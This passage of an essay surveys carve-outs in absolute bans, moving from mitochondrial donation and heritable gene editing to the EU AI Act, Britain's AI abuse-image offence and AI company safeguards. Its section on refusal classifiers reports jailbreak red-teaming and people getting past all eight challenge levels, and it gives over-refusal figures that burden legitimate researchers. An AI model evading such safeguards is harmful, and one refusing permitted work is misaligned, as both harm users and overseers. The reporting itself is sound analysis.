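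Australia had to change its criminal law to allow mitochondrial donation. Its cloning statute made it an offence to alter a human cell's genome intending descendants to inherit the change, and it had no medical exception. In 2022 Parliament passed Maeve's Law, named after a girl with mitochondrial disease, which permits mitochondrial donation under licence and keeps the offence for other alterations. The scheme allows research and a clinical trial first, and wider treatment only later. Mary Herbert, the senior scientist on the Newcastle study, now leads a trial from Monash University in Melbourne.

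### The first eight British children

By the time Hyslop and colleagues published their results in July 2025, the regulator had approved 32 women for mitochondrial donation. The clinic had injected sperm into the eggs of 22 of them. Three of these women had no usable fertilised eggs, and eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and one was still pregnant. Embryo testing, which the clinic offered to women with a better chance of a healthy embryo, led to pregnancies in 16 of 39 patients and to 18 births.

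Five of the eight children had no faulty mitochondrial DNA that the standard blood test could detect. In the other three, 5, 12 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty. Symptoms become more likely above about 60 per cent, so these are good results, but nobody can yet explain the two highest levels. A little of the mother's mitochondrial DNA is always carried over with her pronuclei, but it never exceeded 4 per cent in 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, and the embryologists had not carried over unusual amounts in the two unexplained cases.

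The mother's share of the mitochondrial DNA can also increase later. Her DNA completely replaces the donor's in about a fifth of the stem cell lines grown from such embryos. In one of six babies born after maternal spindle transfer in an infertility study abroad, 40 to 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother. Hyslop and colleagues therefore call the treatment a way of reducing risk and want doctors to follow the children for years.

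Under the British rules, the clinic may not measure the faulty DNA in an embryo made by pronuclear transfer before using the embryo in treatment. The restriction keeps the exception narrow, but parents cannot learn how well the procedure worked until a prenatal or newborn test, and none of these women chose a prenatal test.

*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland et al., 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One later had a heart rhythm problem and high blood fats, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away by itself. The oldest child was five. Four are girls, and it will be many years before we can know what mitochondrial DNA they pass on to their own children.

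### What other countries have permitted since

Critics of the British decision say that it broke an absolute prohibition and made further exceptions easier. They are right about the first point, since the government had prohibited every heritable change to an embryo's DNA and now licenses one that it admits is heritable.

*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (2020) predicted that Britain's law on mitochondrial donation was likely to lead to permission for changing nuclear DNA. The National Academies called the British approach "an informative model" for overseeing heritable editing, and noted that Parliament could amend the 1990 Act again to allow it. A country that wanted to permit editing could reuse much of the British framework.

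Defenders reply that the exception is narrow, that the regulator licenses it case by case and that it has not spread. The record within Britain supports them. The regulator has given thirty-two approvals in almost ten years, all for serious mitochondrial disease. Ministers cannot extend the exception to other diseases by regulation, because the power Parliament gave them in 2008 covers only mitochondrial ones, so editing nuclear DNA would need a new Act. But the wording of that power would probably allow regulations to permit editing of the mitochondrial DNA itself, as long as the purpose was to prevent the same diseases.

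Australia has adopted Britain's exception in much the same form. No country had authorised heritable editing by 2025, though some official language had softened. China's guidelines became more conditional in 2024, and Zou and colleagues find South Africa's guidelines of the same year more encouraging than those of other countries. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". These changes fit the critics' prediction, but progress in gene editing since 2012 would explain them at least as well. Neither China nor South Africa had adopted Britain's exception before changing its guidelines.

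In the United States, the rider that bans germline modification has no medical exception, and the FDA reads it as covering mitochondrial donation too. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies concluded that American trials could be ethical if clinics began with male embryos, which cannot pass on the donor's mitochondria, but the rider prevented the FDA from considering even trials limited in this way.

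The same year, a woman who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease gave birth to a boy without it. It was the world's first birth of its kind, and Newcastle had not yet treated anyone. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had led the treatment, and the embryo was transferred in Mexico in 2015. Congress first enacted the rider that December, after the transfer, so the rider was not why the treatment took place abroad. But since 2001 the FDA had required doctors to apply before using such techniques, and Zhang treated the woman without the approval and planned follow-up that a British patient would now have.

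Neither Britain nor the United States has licensed the birth of an edited child, so the British exception for mitochondrial donation has not visibly weakened the ban on nuclear editing. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because embryo editing has not been safe enough for a regulator to approve, with or without a precedent. Several of the companies that now hope to edit embryos are American, despite the stricter US rule.

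Mitochondrial donation has expanded most clearly in what clinics use it for. In the summer of 2026, the journal Nature found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas selling it to women who have no mitochondrial disease but whose eggs are ageing. ScienceNet, a Chinese science site that summarised the investigation, reports that a clinic in Kyiv sells packages from $7,400. The head of a fertility group in the Philippines claimed that the procedure could restore a 40-year-old woman's eggs to the condition of a 25-year-old's.

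There is little evidence that mitochondrial donation helps infertile patients have children. In a study published in 2023, six of 25 participants gave birth, and in a 2019 study, one of 30 did. Neither study had a control group, so it is unknown whether ordinary IVF would have done as well. Herbert called it fundamentally wrong to sell such an expensive treatment without better data.

Britain's decision may have made the technique seem more respectable to these clinics' customers. But those customers would not qualify for it in Britain, where the regulator checks a woman's diagnosis before treatment. Doctors fear that many children have already been born through the technique without long-term monitoring, and some side effects might not appear until adulthood.

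## The medical case for gene-edited babies and the bans it presses on

Mitochondrial donation can help only with faults in 37 genes. Editing the DNA in an embryo's nucleus could in principle prevent thousands of inherited single-gene diseases, so the medical case for it puts more pressure on the bans. Since 2015, expert committees have gone from advising against any attempt to describing how an attempt might go ahead.

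### From "not yet" to ten conditions

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers' closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories could still edit embryos that would not be implanted. The chair of the organising committee, the biologist David Baltimore, said it had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*.

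Fourteen months later an American committee concluded in the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) that clinical trials "might be permitted" after much more research, on ten conditions:

1. The parents have no reasonable alternative.
2. The edit prevents a serious disease or condition.
3. There is convincing evidence that the gene causes the disease or strongly predisposes people to it.
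4. The edit turns the gene into a version that is common in the population and goes with ordinary health.
5. Researchers have credible data on the risks and likely benefits.
6. Overseers rigorously monitor the participants' health and safety during the trial.
7. Researchers plan to follow the families for several generations, while respecting their autonomy.
8. The work is as open as patients' privacy allows.
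9. The public takes part in a continuing review of the benefits and risks.
10. Reliable oversight prevents the technique from spreading to other purposes.

The 2015 organisers wanted a consensus, but the 2017 committee asked only for public participation, which would let a country go ahead while its people still disagreed. The academies' news release, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), said the technique was "not ready to be tried in humans" but that "caution does not mean prohibition".

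The committee admitted that phrases such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" were "necessarily vague". One commentary, *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, argued that this vagueness made the conditions very permissive. The committee thought some opponents might instead find the conditions too strict for any trial to meet.

The reach of a term like "serious" depends largely on who applies it. Britain's fertility regulator decides which conditions are serious enough for clinics to test embryos for, and by 2020 its list had more than 600 entries, according to the National Academies. The list's length may reflect only the number of serious genetic diseases. But the regulator had also begun to allow selection for a purpose other than avoiding disease in the child, by letting parents choose an embryo as a tissue match for a sick brother or sister.

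In a 2020 report published by the National Academies, an international commission set narrower conditions for the first uses, limiting them to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with little or no chance of producing an unaffected embryo. Doctors were not to transfer an edited embryo that had never had the faulty gene, because the child would bear the risks of editing and gain nothing from it. The commission also wanted an international body to advise before any country allowed a new kind of use. The American committee had been willing to leave much to professional guidelines in 2017, but the commission doubted that self-regulation would be enough and asked countries without penalties to consider them.

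Critics thought the change of tone mattered more than the details. The Center for Genetics and Society complained in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (2020) that the consensus against heritable changes "has collapsed" and that experts were now mostly drawing up a roadmap. This fairly describes the expert committees but not governments, since 75 countries still prohibited heritable editing that year.

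### He Jiankui's experiment

The commission met because He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had already created gene-edited babies. In 2017 he began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. Cohen (2019) explains in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* that the fathers were not going to infect their children, because antiviral drugs controlled their infections and the clinic would wash the virus out of the sperm. He Jiankui wanted to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, and so spare them the stigma their fathers had suffered. His method was to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Eight couples enrolled. Twin girls were born in October 2018, and a Chinese court later disclosed the birth of a third child.

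The experiment failed most of the 2017 conditions. There were reasonable alternatives, since people have simpler ways to avoid HIV. A working CCR5 gene does not cause any disease. The committee had wanted editors to replace a harmful version of a gene with the ordinary healthy one, but He Jiankui disabled a healthy gene, and he did the work in secret.

The safety data were poor even by He Jiankui's own standard. In January 2017, at a small meeting in California, he described tests on mice, monkeys and nonviable embryos, and said that creating edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethics approval.

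The experiment became public just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called it irresponsible and criticised its medical rationale, design, secrecy and treatment of the participants. The statement also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, so the organisers wanted clearer conditions rather than a firmer ban.

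China was harsher. Investigators accused He Jiankui of fabricating ethics documents (Grens, *Scientist Forged Ethical Reviews for CRISPRed Babies*). A court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine without a licence. The Chinese bioethicists Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the published wording of the judgment could be read in different ways. They quote its condemnation of the use of techniques whose "safety and efficacy have not been proven", which might suggest that the same act would be acceptable with a proven technique. The criminal offence that China created in December 2020 removed that doubt for the time being.

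### Did the conditions encourage him?

In March 2017, He Jiankui used the American report to try to win over the hospital's ethics reviewers, writing that the American academies had approved the editing of embryos for serious disease "for the first time". MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* points out that the academies are not a regulator and do not approve experiments, but argues that he had understood the report's basic message. *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* (Begley, 2019) reports that he claimed in Hong Kong to have met the report's conditions. Richard Hynes, who had co-chaired the committee, called this "a shock".

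Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*, also mention He Jiankui's invitations to speak at meetings on the ethics of editing, and a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which found that heritable editing could sometimes be permissible. The report came out in July 2018, too late to have influenced the decision to start the twins' pregnancy, since He Jiankui had told colleagues of a pregnancy that April.

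The timing also counts against blaming the American report, because He Jiankui had already chosen CCR5 and tested the edit in animals when the academies published it on 14 February 2017. Several scientists told him not to go further. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised his company, wrote that the experiment did not address "a true unmet medical need". William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who had spent hours discussing the subject with him, said "I didn't green-light his work" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018).

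He Jiankui also broke China's 2003 guidelines, which had no carve-out for medicine, and defended himself by citing advice from a foreign committee's report. If the investigators were right about the forged documents, that defence may not have persuaded the people he wrote it for, though Cohen notes that China released no proof of forgery. He probably used the report as a respectable argument for something he already meant to do.

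The silence of He Jiankui's colleagues looks like a more serious failure. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before it became public, including people who had helped write the 2017 report. Some objected in private and others congratulated him. The 2020 commission asked for a clear way to report such concerns, which might have done more good in 2018 than stricter wording.

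Another scientist, the Russian researcher Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he was editing a gene linked to deafness in human embryos and awaiting permission to implant them. The Russian health ministry replied that clinical use would be "premature", according to the National Academies' *One Year After Hong Kong Summit*. His case shows that the prospect of permission can also lead a scientist to apply to a regulator instead of acting in secret.

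### Couples whom embryo testing cannot help

Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease do not need editing, because they can use embryo testing to find an unaffected embryo. The table shows how well testing works for different parents. A child needs two faulty copies of the gene to have a recessive disease, but only one to have a dominant disease.

| Parents | Embryos expected to escape the disease | Chance that all of five embryos are affected |
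|---|---|---|
| Both healthy carriers of a recessive disease | 75% | 0.1% |
| One has a single faulty copy for a dominant disease | 50% | 3% |
| Both have a single faulty copy for a dominant disease | 25% | 24% |
| Both have the same recessive disease | 0% | 100% |

The chance in the last column is the affected share raised to the fifth power, so for the third couple it is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. Only the couple in the bottom row cannot have an unaffected embryo. The same is true of a person with two faulty copies of the gene for a dominant disease, whoever the other parent is.

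Such couples are rare, and they could use donated eggs or sperm, as Foong notes in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The 2017 committee did not expect editing to have much effect on how common these diseases are. But such couples may become more common. Doctors now use gene editing to treat people with inherited diseases, and these patients can still pass on their mutations, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out. Two people successfully treated for sickle cell disease might well want children together. Some parents also object to embryo testing because it involves discarding embryos.

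Editing would not suit the couples in the other rows very well, even as a way to rescue affected embryos. An editor works best in a newly fertilised egg, which has no spare cells to test, so the clinic would probably have to edit every embryo before knowing which ones needed it. That would expose healthy embryos to the risk, something the 2020 commission had tried to prevent.

### The embryo experiments of 2026

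Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly, often losing large pieces of a chromosome or all of it. A newer tool called a base editor nicks one strand and changes a single letter. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported trying this on newly fertilised human eggs in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes that affect haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They had no plan to start a pregnancy.

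The team examined PCSK9 in 77 cells from one set of 13 embryos. The edit had reached both copies of the gene in 47 cells, one copy in 18 and neither in 12. Seven of nine embryos that had reached at least the four-cell stage were mosaics, meaning their cells differed genetically. Embryo growth depended heavily on how the team delivered the editor. When the team injected it as a protein into fertilised eggs, 8 of 25 embryos grew for several days, but when it injected RNA instructions for making the editor, all 19 stopped growing early.

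The preprint reported no large deletions after base editing. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), the version that Nature published on 9 September reported that large deletions did occur, though much less often than with ordinary CRISPR, and that the editor made unpredictable changes elsewhere. Egli said that safe clinical use was "currently not possible". The Hastings Center's *Off Target* had already warned that coverage of the preprint risked making the technique look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supported, and the published results showed that the warning was right about safety.

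Critics also worried about where the research would lead. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, called it "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Egli disagreed, arguing that the experiments had shown toxicity that nobody could justify without a medical need. The lead scientist, Stepan Jerabek, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team had set out to understand DNA repair, not to develop a way to modify embryos. But Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company, helped pay for the work, and three of the scientists were affiliated with the company.

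Whatever the team intended, learning to deliver the editor as a protein clearly brings edited babies closer. But the same experiments produced the best recent evidence that clinics should not try to create them, and a ban on laboratory research would have prevented both results. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the stem-cell biologist Knoepfler (2026) supports keeping such research legal while temporarily banning its use to create a child.

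### Treatment, prevention and enhancement

All the expert committees would begin with serious disease. The difficulty is that the purposes run into each other:

- Treatment: correcting the sickle cell mutation in an embryo that would otherwise develop into a child with the disease.
- Prevention: switching off PCSK9 in a healthy embryo to lower the adult's risk of heart disease.
- Enhancement: changing genes in the hope of a more intelligent or athletic child.

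Strictly speaking, the first example is prevention too, since a day-old embryo has no symptoms to treat. The second is close to enhancement, because almost anybody could benefit from less cholesterol, and the edit would make a person healthier than normal without repairing any fault. Avoiding heart attacks can still be called a medical aim and improving memory a non-medical one, but then the line depends on the goal of the edit rather than on whether anything was wrong with the embryo.

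The fourth of the 2017 conditions gives a regulator a more definite test. It requires an edit to produce a common version of the gene that is associated with ordinary health, so a scientist may correct the sickle cell mutation but may not disable CCR5 or PCSK9, however good the reason. This rule would also exclude some real treatments. One of the Columbia edits keeps fetal haemoglobin switched on in adults, which eases sickle cell disease, but it copies a naturally occurring variant that is not the usual one.

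There is already pressure to edit embryos for more than single-gene diseases. According to the Nature comment *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), modelling suggests that editing could in theory reduce the risk of common diseases, but with considerable danger and uncertain benefit. He Jiankui publicly rejected editing for intelligence, but told a business consultant that he hoped to move from CCR5 to genes linked to heart disease.

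### The companies and their critics

By 2025 three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies, according to Undark (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics in New York. Origin hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and argues that it may be time to reconsider the law (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

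The medical argument is that a single edit in a fertilised egg could spare a person a lifetime of illness. Doctors who treat a patient later have to reach billions of cells, often after the disease has done damage. Egli accepts this argument in principle and rejects only the claim that the technique is ready. Michelle Lynn Hall, a life-sciences investor quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, thinks it "more humane to cure the disease earlier vs later".

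American companies also have a reasonable complaint about the budget rider, because better safety data cannot get them a trial while it stands. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that Preventive has been looking for sites abroad, including the United Arab Emirates. The company could become the first to test the Emirates' exception for therapeutic changes. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it wants to prevent severe disease and is still doing preclinical research.

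Critics doubt that commercial companies would stop at severe disease. Tie has said that Origin will work only on diseases that are severe and well understood. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she paused and answered that "the technology is not ready for that", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*. She also mentioned a strong gut reaction to the idea. Her answer is weaker than a promise not to sell enhancements, though it does not show that Origin plans to sell them.

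A harder objection is that laboratory work cannot fully establish safety. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told Scientific American that "the real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child". The first children would therefore be test subjects who could not consent. Saha also said that some people take the apparent good health of He Jiankui's twins as evidence of safety, but two young children are far too few to establish it.

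In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They doubted it was medically needed, given the alternatives, and thought the risks too great. That November, after news reports about the startups, they repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* and asked regulators, funders and journals to deny recognition to anyone who ignored existing rules. They also feared that a scandal over embryos would damage trust in treatments that edit a patient's own cells. The gene therapy field has a stake in avoiding such a scandal, but the fear may still be reasonable.

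### A moratorium or a permanent ban with exceptions

Suppose base editing became safe in 2030. Under a ten-year moratorium ending in 2035, two people with sickle cell disease who wanted an unaffected child of their own would have to wait another five years. Under a permanent ban with a medical exception, a regulator could consider their case at once, as the British regulator does with mitochondrial donation.

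The moratorium would be simpler to enforce while it lasted, because every pregnancy with an edited embryo would be a breach and nobody would have to decide whether a disease was serious or an alternative reasonable. It would also give no company a lawful first case to build on. Its weakness is that when it expires, people who want to keep the prohibition have to win a new decision that their opponents have had years to prepare for, whereas under a permanent ban it is the people who want a wider exception who have to win the argument.

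However, end dates can move, as Congress has shown by renewing the American rider. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years", a moratorium that would last until at least 2036.

The three organisations also set conditions that are not tied to a date: strong governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data from several generations of monkeys. Macaques take about four years to mature, so even two generations would take most of the decade. In practice the proposal resembles the 2017 report, but with stricter conditions and presented as a moratorium rather than as permission. A scientist would find it much harder to cite it to a hospital ethics board as approval.

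## Exceptions in present rules on dangerous AI capabilities

Hardly anyone has used the medical exceptions in embryo law, apart from the one for mitochondrial donation, because the techniques are still too dangerous. AI, by contrast, is already on sale, and hospitals, police forces and software companies want some of the capabilities that worry governments, so people start relying on an exception to an AI rule almost as soon as the rule takes effect.

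### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists forbidden uses of AI. The list has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide by the software consultancy INNOQ, describes the article as "an absolute prohibition" but mentions "narrow law enforcement exceptions" in the next sentence.

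The rules also forbid selling software that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily signals for use in workplaces or schools, or using it there. The exception, quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, is for "medical or safety reasons". This is narrower than the BWC's exception, which allows any peaceful purpose. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow it further. They define safety as protecting life and health, so a shop may not use the software on its cashiers to prevent theft, and they do not count general monitoring of staff stress as medical.

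The definition of the banned software also excludes tools that detect tiredness or pain, because the Act does not count these as emotions. A haulage company can therefore use a camera to notice a driver falling asleep without needing the exception. The ban also does not cover a shop that reads its customers' faces, though other rules do. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the guidelines set four conditions that must all be met before the ban applies, so a company need only show that one is missing. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission expects a case-by-case assessment.

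Such an exception is most likely to be abused gradually. A warehouse might install cameras to detect panic near dangerous machinery, then later let managers consult the recordings for performance reviews. The second use would be illegal, but an inspector would have to find out who had opened the files and why. That is still easier than proving what a scientist intends to do with a vial of anthrax, because computer systems often log who has used them.

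The police exceptions concern live biometric identification, which usually means comparing the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted faces. Article 5 forbids police to do this in public places except for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
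- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for a valid purpose, the police may carry out such a search only if the country has passed a law allowing them and a court or independent authority approves each one, with limits on its time, place and targets. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Unlike the American biodefence agencies, European police therefore cannot decide for themselves whether what they do is allowed.

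Limiting the ban to "live" use leaves a larger gap. If officers record the crowd and search the footage the next day, Article 5 does not apply. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and allows them under conditions. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted in July postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). For those sixteen months, police can search recorded footage without the safeguards the Act attached to such searches, though data protection law still applies.

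### Armies and laboratories

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not require a regulator to approve these systems, nor does it limit them to listed purposes. The usual justification is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. If a police force later adopts a military system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

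The AI Act restricts civilians and excludes armies, which reverses the arrangement in weapons treaties such as the BWC, where the restrictions apply first to armies and civilians get the exceptions. The exclusion probably made the Act easier for governments to accept, as the peaceful-purposes clause did for the BWC. It also means that how well Article 5 works doesn't show how well Europe controls military AI.

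Article 2 also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the testing of any system before it goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A university can therefore build software that reads emotions to study whether it works, but a company cannot use the exemption to try such software out on its own staff.

### The amendments of 2026

The European Parliament approved the July amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The amendments were mainly meant to simplify the law and delay parts of it, but they also extended Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has forbidden AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). The Commission had not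 proposed this ban. The member states' governments added it in March 2026, and Parliament wanted something similar, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The carve-out for images of adults requires consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Editing a picture is also lawful if it does not expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act. Consent does not exempt child abuse material from the ban.

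The ban covers both using and selling such a system. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which reported the provisional deal negotiators reached in May, says a seller can break the ban by selling either a system whose purpose is to make such images or any system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them. A company with an innocent purpose can therefore still break the ban. Under the BWC, a vaccine maker that runs its laboratory carelessly has not made a weapon, but the European rule treats carelessness with a dual-use product as a breach, so the regulator does not have to prove intent. The meaning of "reasonable" is open to dispute, and the ban has not been in force long enough for anyone to settle it.

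| Subject | What stays outside the ban | Form of carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Medical and safety uses | Purpose test |
| Live face searches by police | Searches for three purposes | Purpose test, with a licence for each search and a time limit |
| Searches of recorded footage | All of them, under other rules | Narrower definition |
| Military and national security systems | All of them | Narrower definition, based on purpose |
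| Research, and testing before sale | Everything except real-world trials | Narrower definition |
| Sexual images of real adults | Images made with explicit consent | Narrower definition |

Article 5 now covers more than it did when it was adopted, and the July amendments left the older exceptions in place. The weakening has come from delays to the rules around it.

### Britain's offence and its testing defence

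It was already illegal in Britain to make or possess child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not to possess an AI model adapted to produce them. Offenders train ordinary image models on abuse pictures or on photographs of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, about 265 times the 2024 total.

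The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating CSA images, so it does not cover a general image model that someone misuses. In a factsheet also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

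The Act also gives defences to people preventing or investigating crime, to the intelligence agencies and to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Defendants bear the burden of proving that one of these defences applies to them, as d'Almeida's theory of exceptions implies they should. A company that kept an illegal model to study it could argue that it was preventing crime, but it would have to make that argument in a criminal court.

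Testers may also have to produce abuse images to find out whether a model can, and producing them is a crime. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, a Home Office paper, said in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed. The ban was therefore hindering its own aim of preventing such images. Much the same reasoning supports threat assessment in biodefence.

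The law therefore lets ministers authorise testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and they can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped shape the law.

The exception grew while the bill was before Parliament. The first version covered only tests of abuse-image generators. The final version also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and ministers can extend the list of offences if Parliament agrees. Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence, but it has no vote on who receives an authorisation. Ministers may even authorise their own officials, which resembles the weakness in American biodefence, but here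 Parliament debated the exception in public before anybody used it.

The law permits testing but does not require it. Some campaigners thought the government should go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

The power to create the testing defence also came into force before the offence. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and under its commencement rules the power took effect automatically two months later. The offence needs a separate order from ministers, which they had not made by late August. The law firm DWF warned police in July that much of the Act was not yet in force. Testers will have no new defence until ministers use the power to make regulations and Parliament approves them.

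### Refusals for the public

Article 5 of the AI Act does not cover hacking or biological weapons. Another part of the Act requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce such risks, but the companies largely decide for themselves which requests to refuse.

Developers usually enforce these rules in two layers. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they run a separate program, called a classifier, that reads the conversation and blocks what the model should not have answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic listed the kinds of content to allow and to block, then used another model to turn the list into thousands of training examples. In the company's example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.

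The researchers then tried 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick the model. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computing by about a quarter and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in 260 conversations. In a public challenge that February, four people still got through all eight levels. Anthropic has since built versions that need less computing.

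The average of one refusal in 260 includes everyone who asks for recipes or help with a letter, so it understates the effect on a virologist who asks about viruses all day. Mistaken refusals fall mostly on people whose honest work looks like an attacker's, and these people are also the best placed to build defences.

### Trusted access for defenders and researchers

AI companies make exceptions through trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. In treaty terms, this is a case-by-case licence, except that the company that grants the licence also sells the product.

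OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs the Trusted Access for Cyber programme for people who defend computer systems. Applicants show a government identity document and go through "know your customer" checks like a bank's. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret key held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who do not comply keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to the standard level of access.

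OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a smaller scheme for biology, which offered vetted institutions working on biodefence and the life sciences a version with fewer restrictions. The company planned to consider each applicant's identity, intended use of the model, and laboratory safety and security. This is closer to a purpose test than an identity check is, because it covers the project as well as the applicant.

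Vetting can fail in several ways. A thief can take over an approved account, which the passkeys are meant to prevent. An approved person can turn out to be dangerous. If the anthrax letters of 2001 were an insider's work, an identity check would have given the laboratory's managers no new information. Vetting can also turn away honest people. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them, and some security researchers prefer to stay anonymous.

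Companies have published much more about their classifiers' errors than about their programmes for granting exceptions. Outsiders would need to know what share of approved users later misused their access and what share of honest applicants were rejected. Without those figures, they cannot tell whether a programme is careful, lax, or so strict that it helps only large firms.

An AI company also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from each customer it approves. American agencies had a similar conflict when they granted exemptions from the 2014 funding pause to projects they were paying for. But a scandal would cost the company far more than one customer's fees, and the company can close an account at once.

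Governments may instead object that access is too restricted. A few American companies run most trusted access programmes for the strongest models, so a hospital or bank in another country could have the same complaint as the BWC's importing countries, but it would have no equivalent of Article X to cite.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried a limit with no exceptions. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test instead of 90.5. Its predecessor had scored 33.

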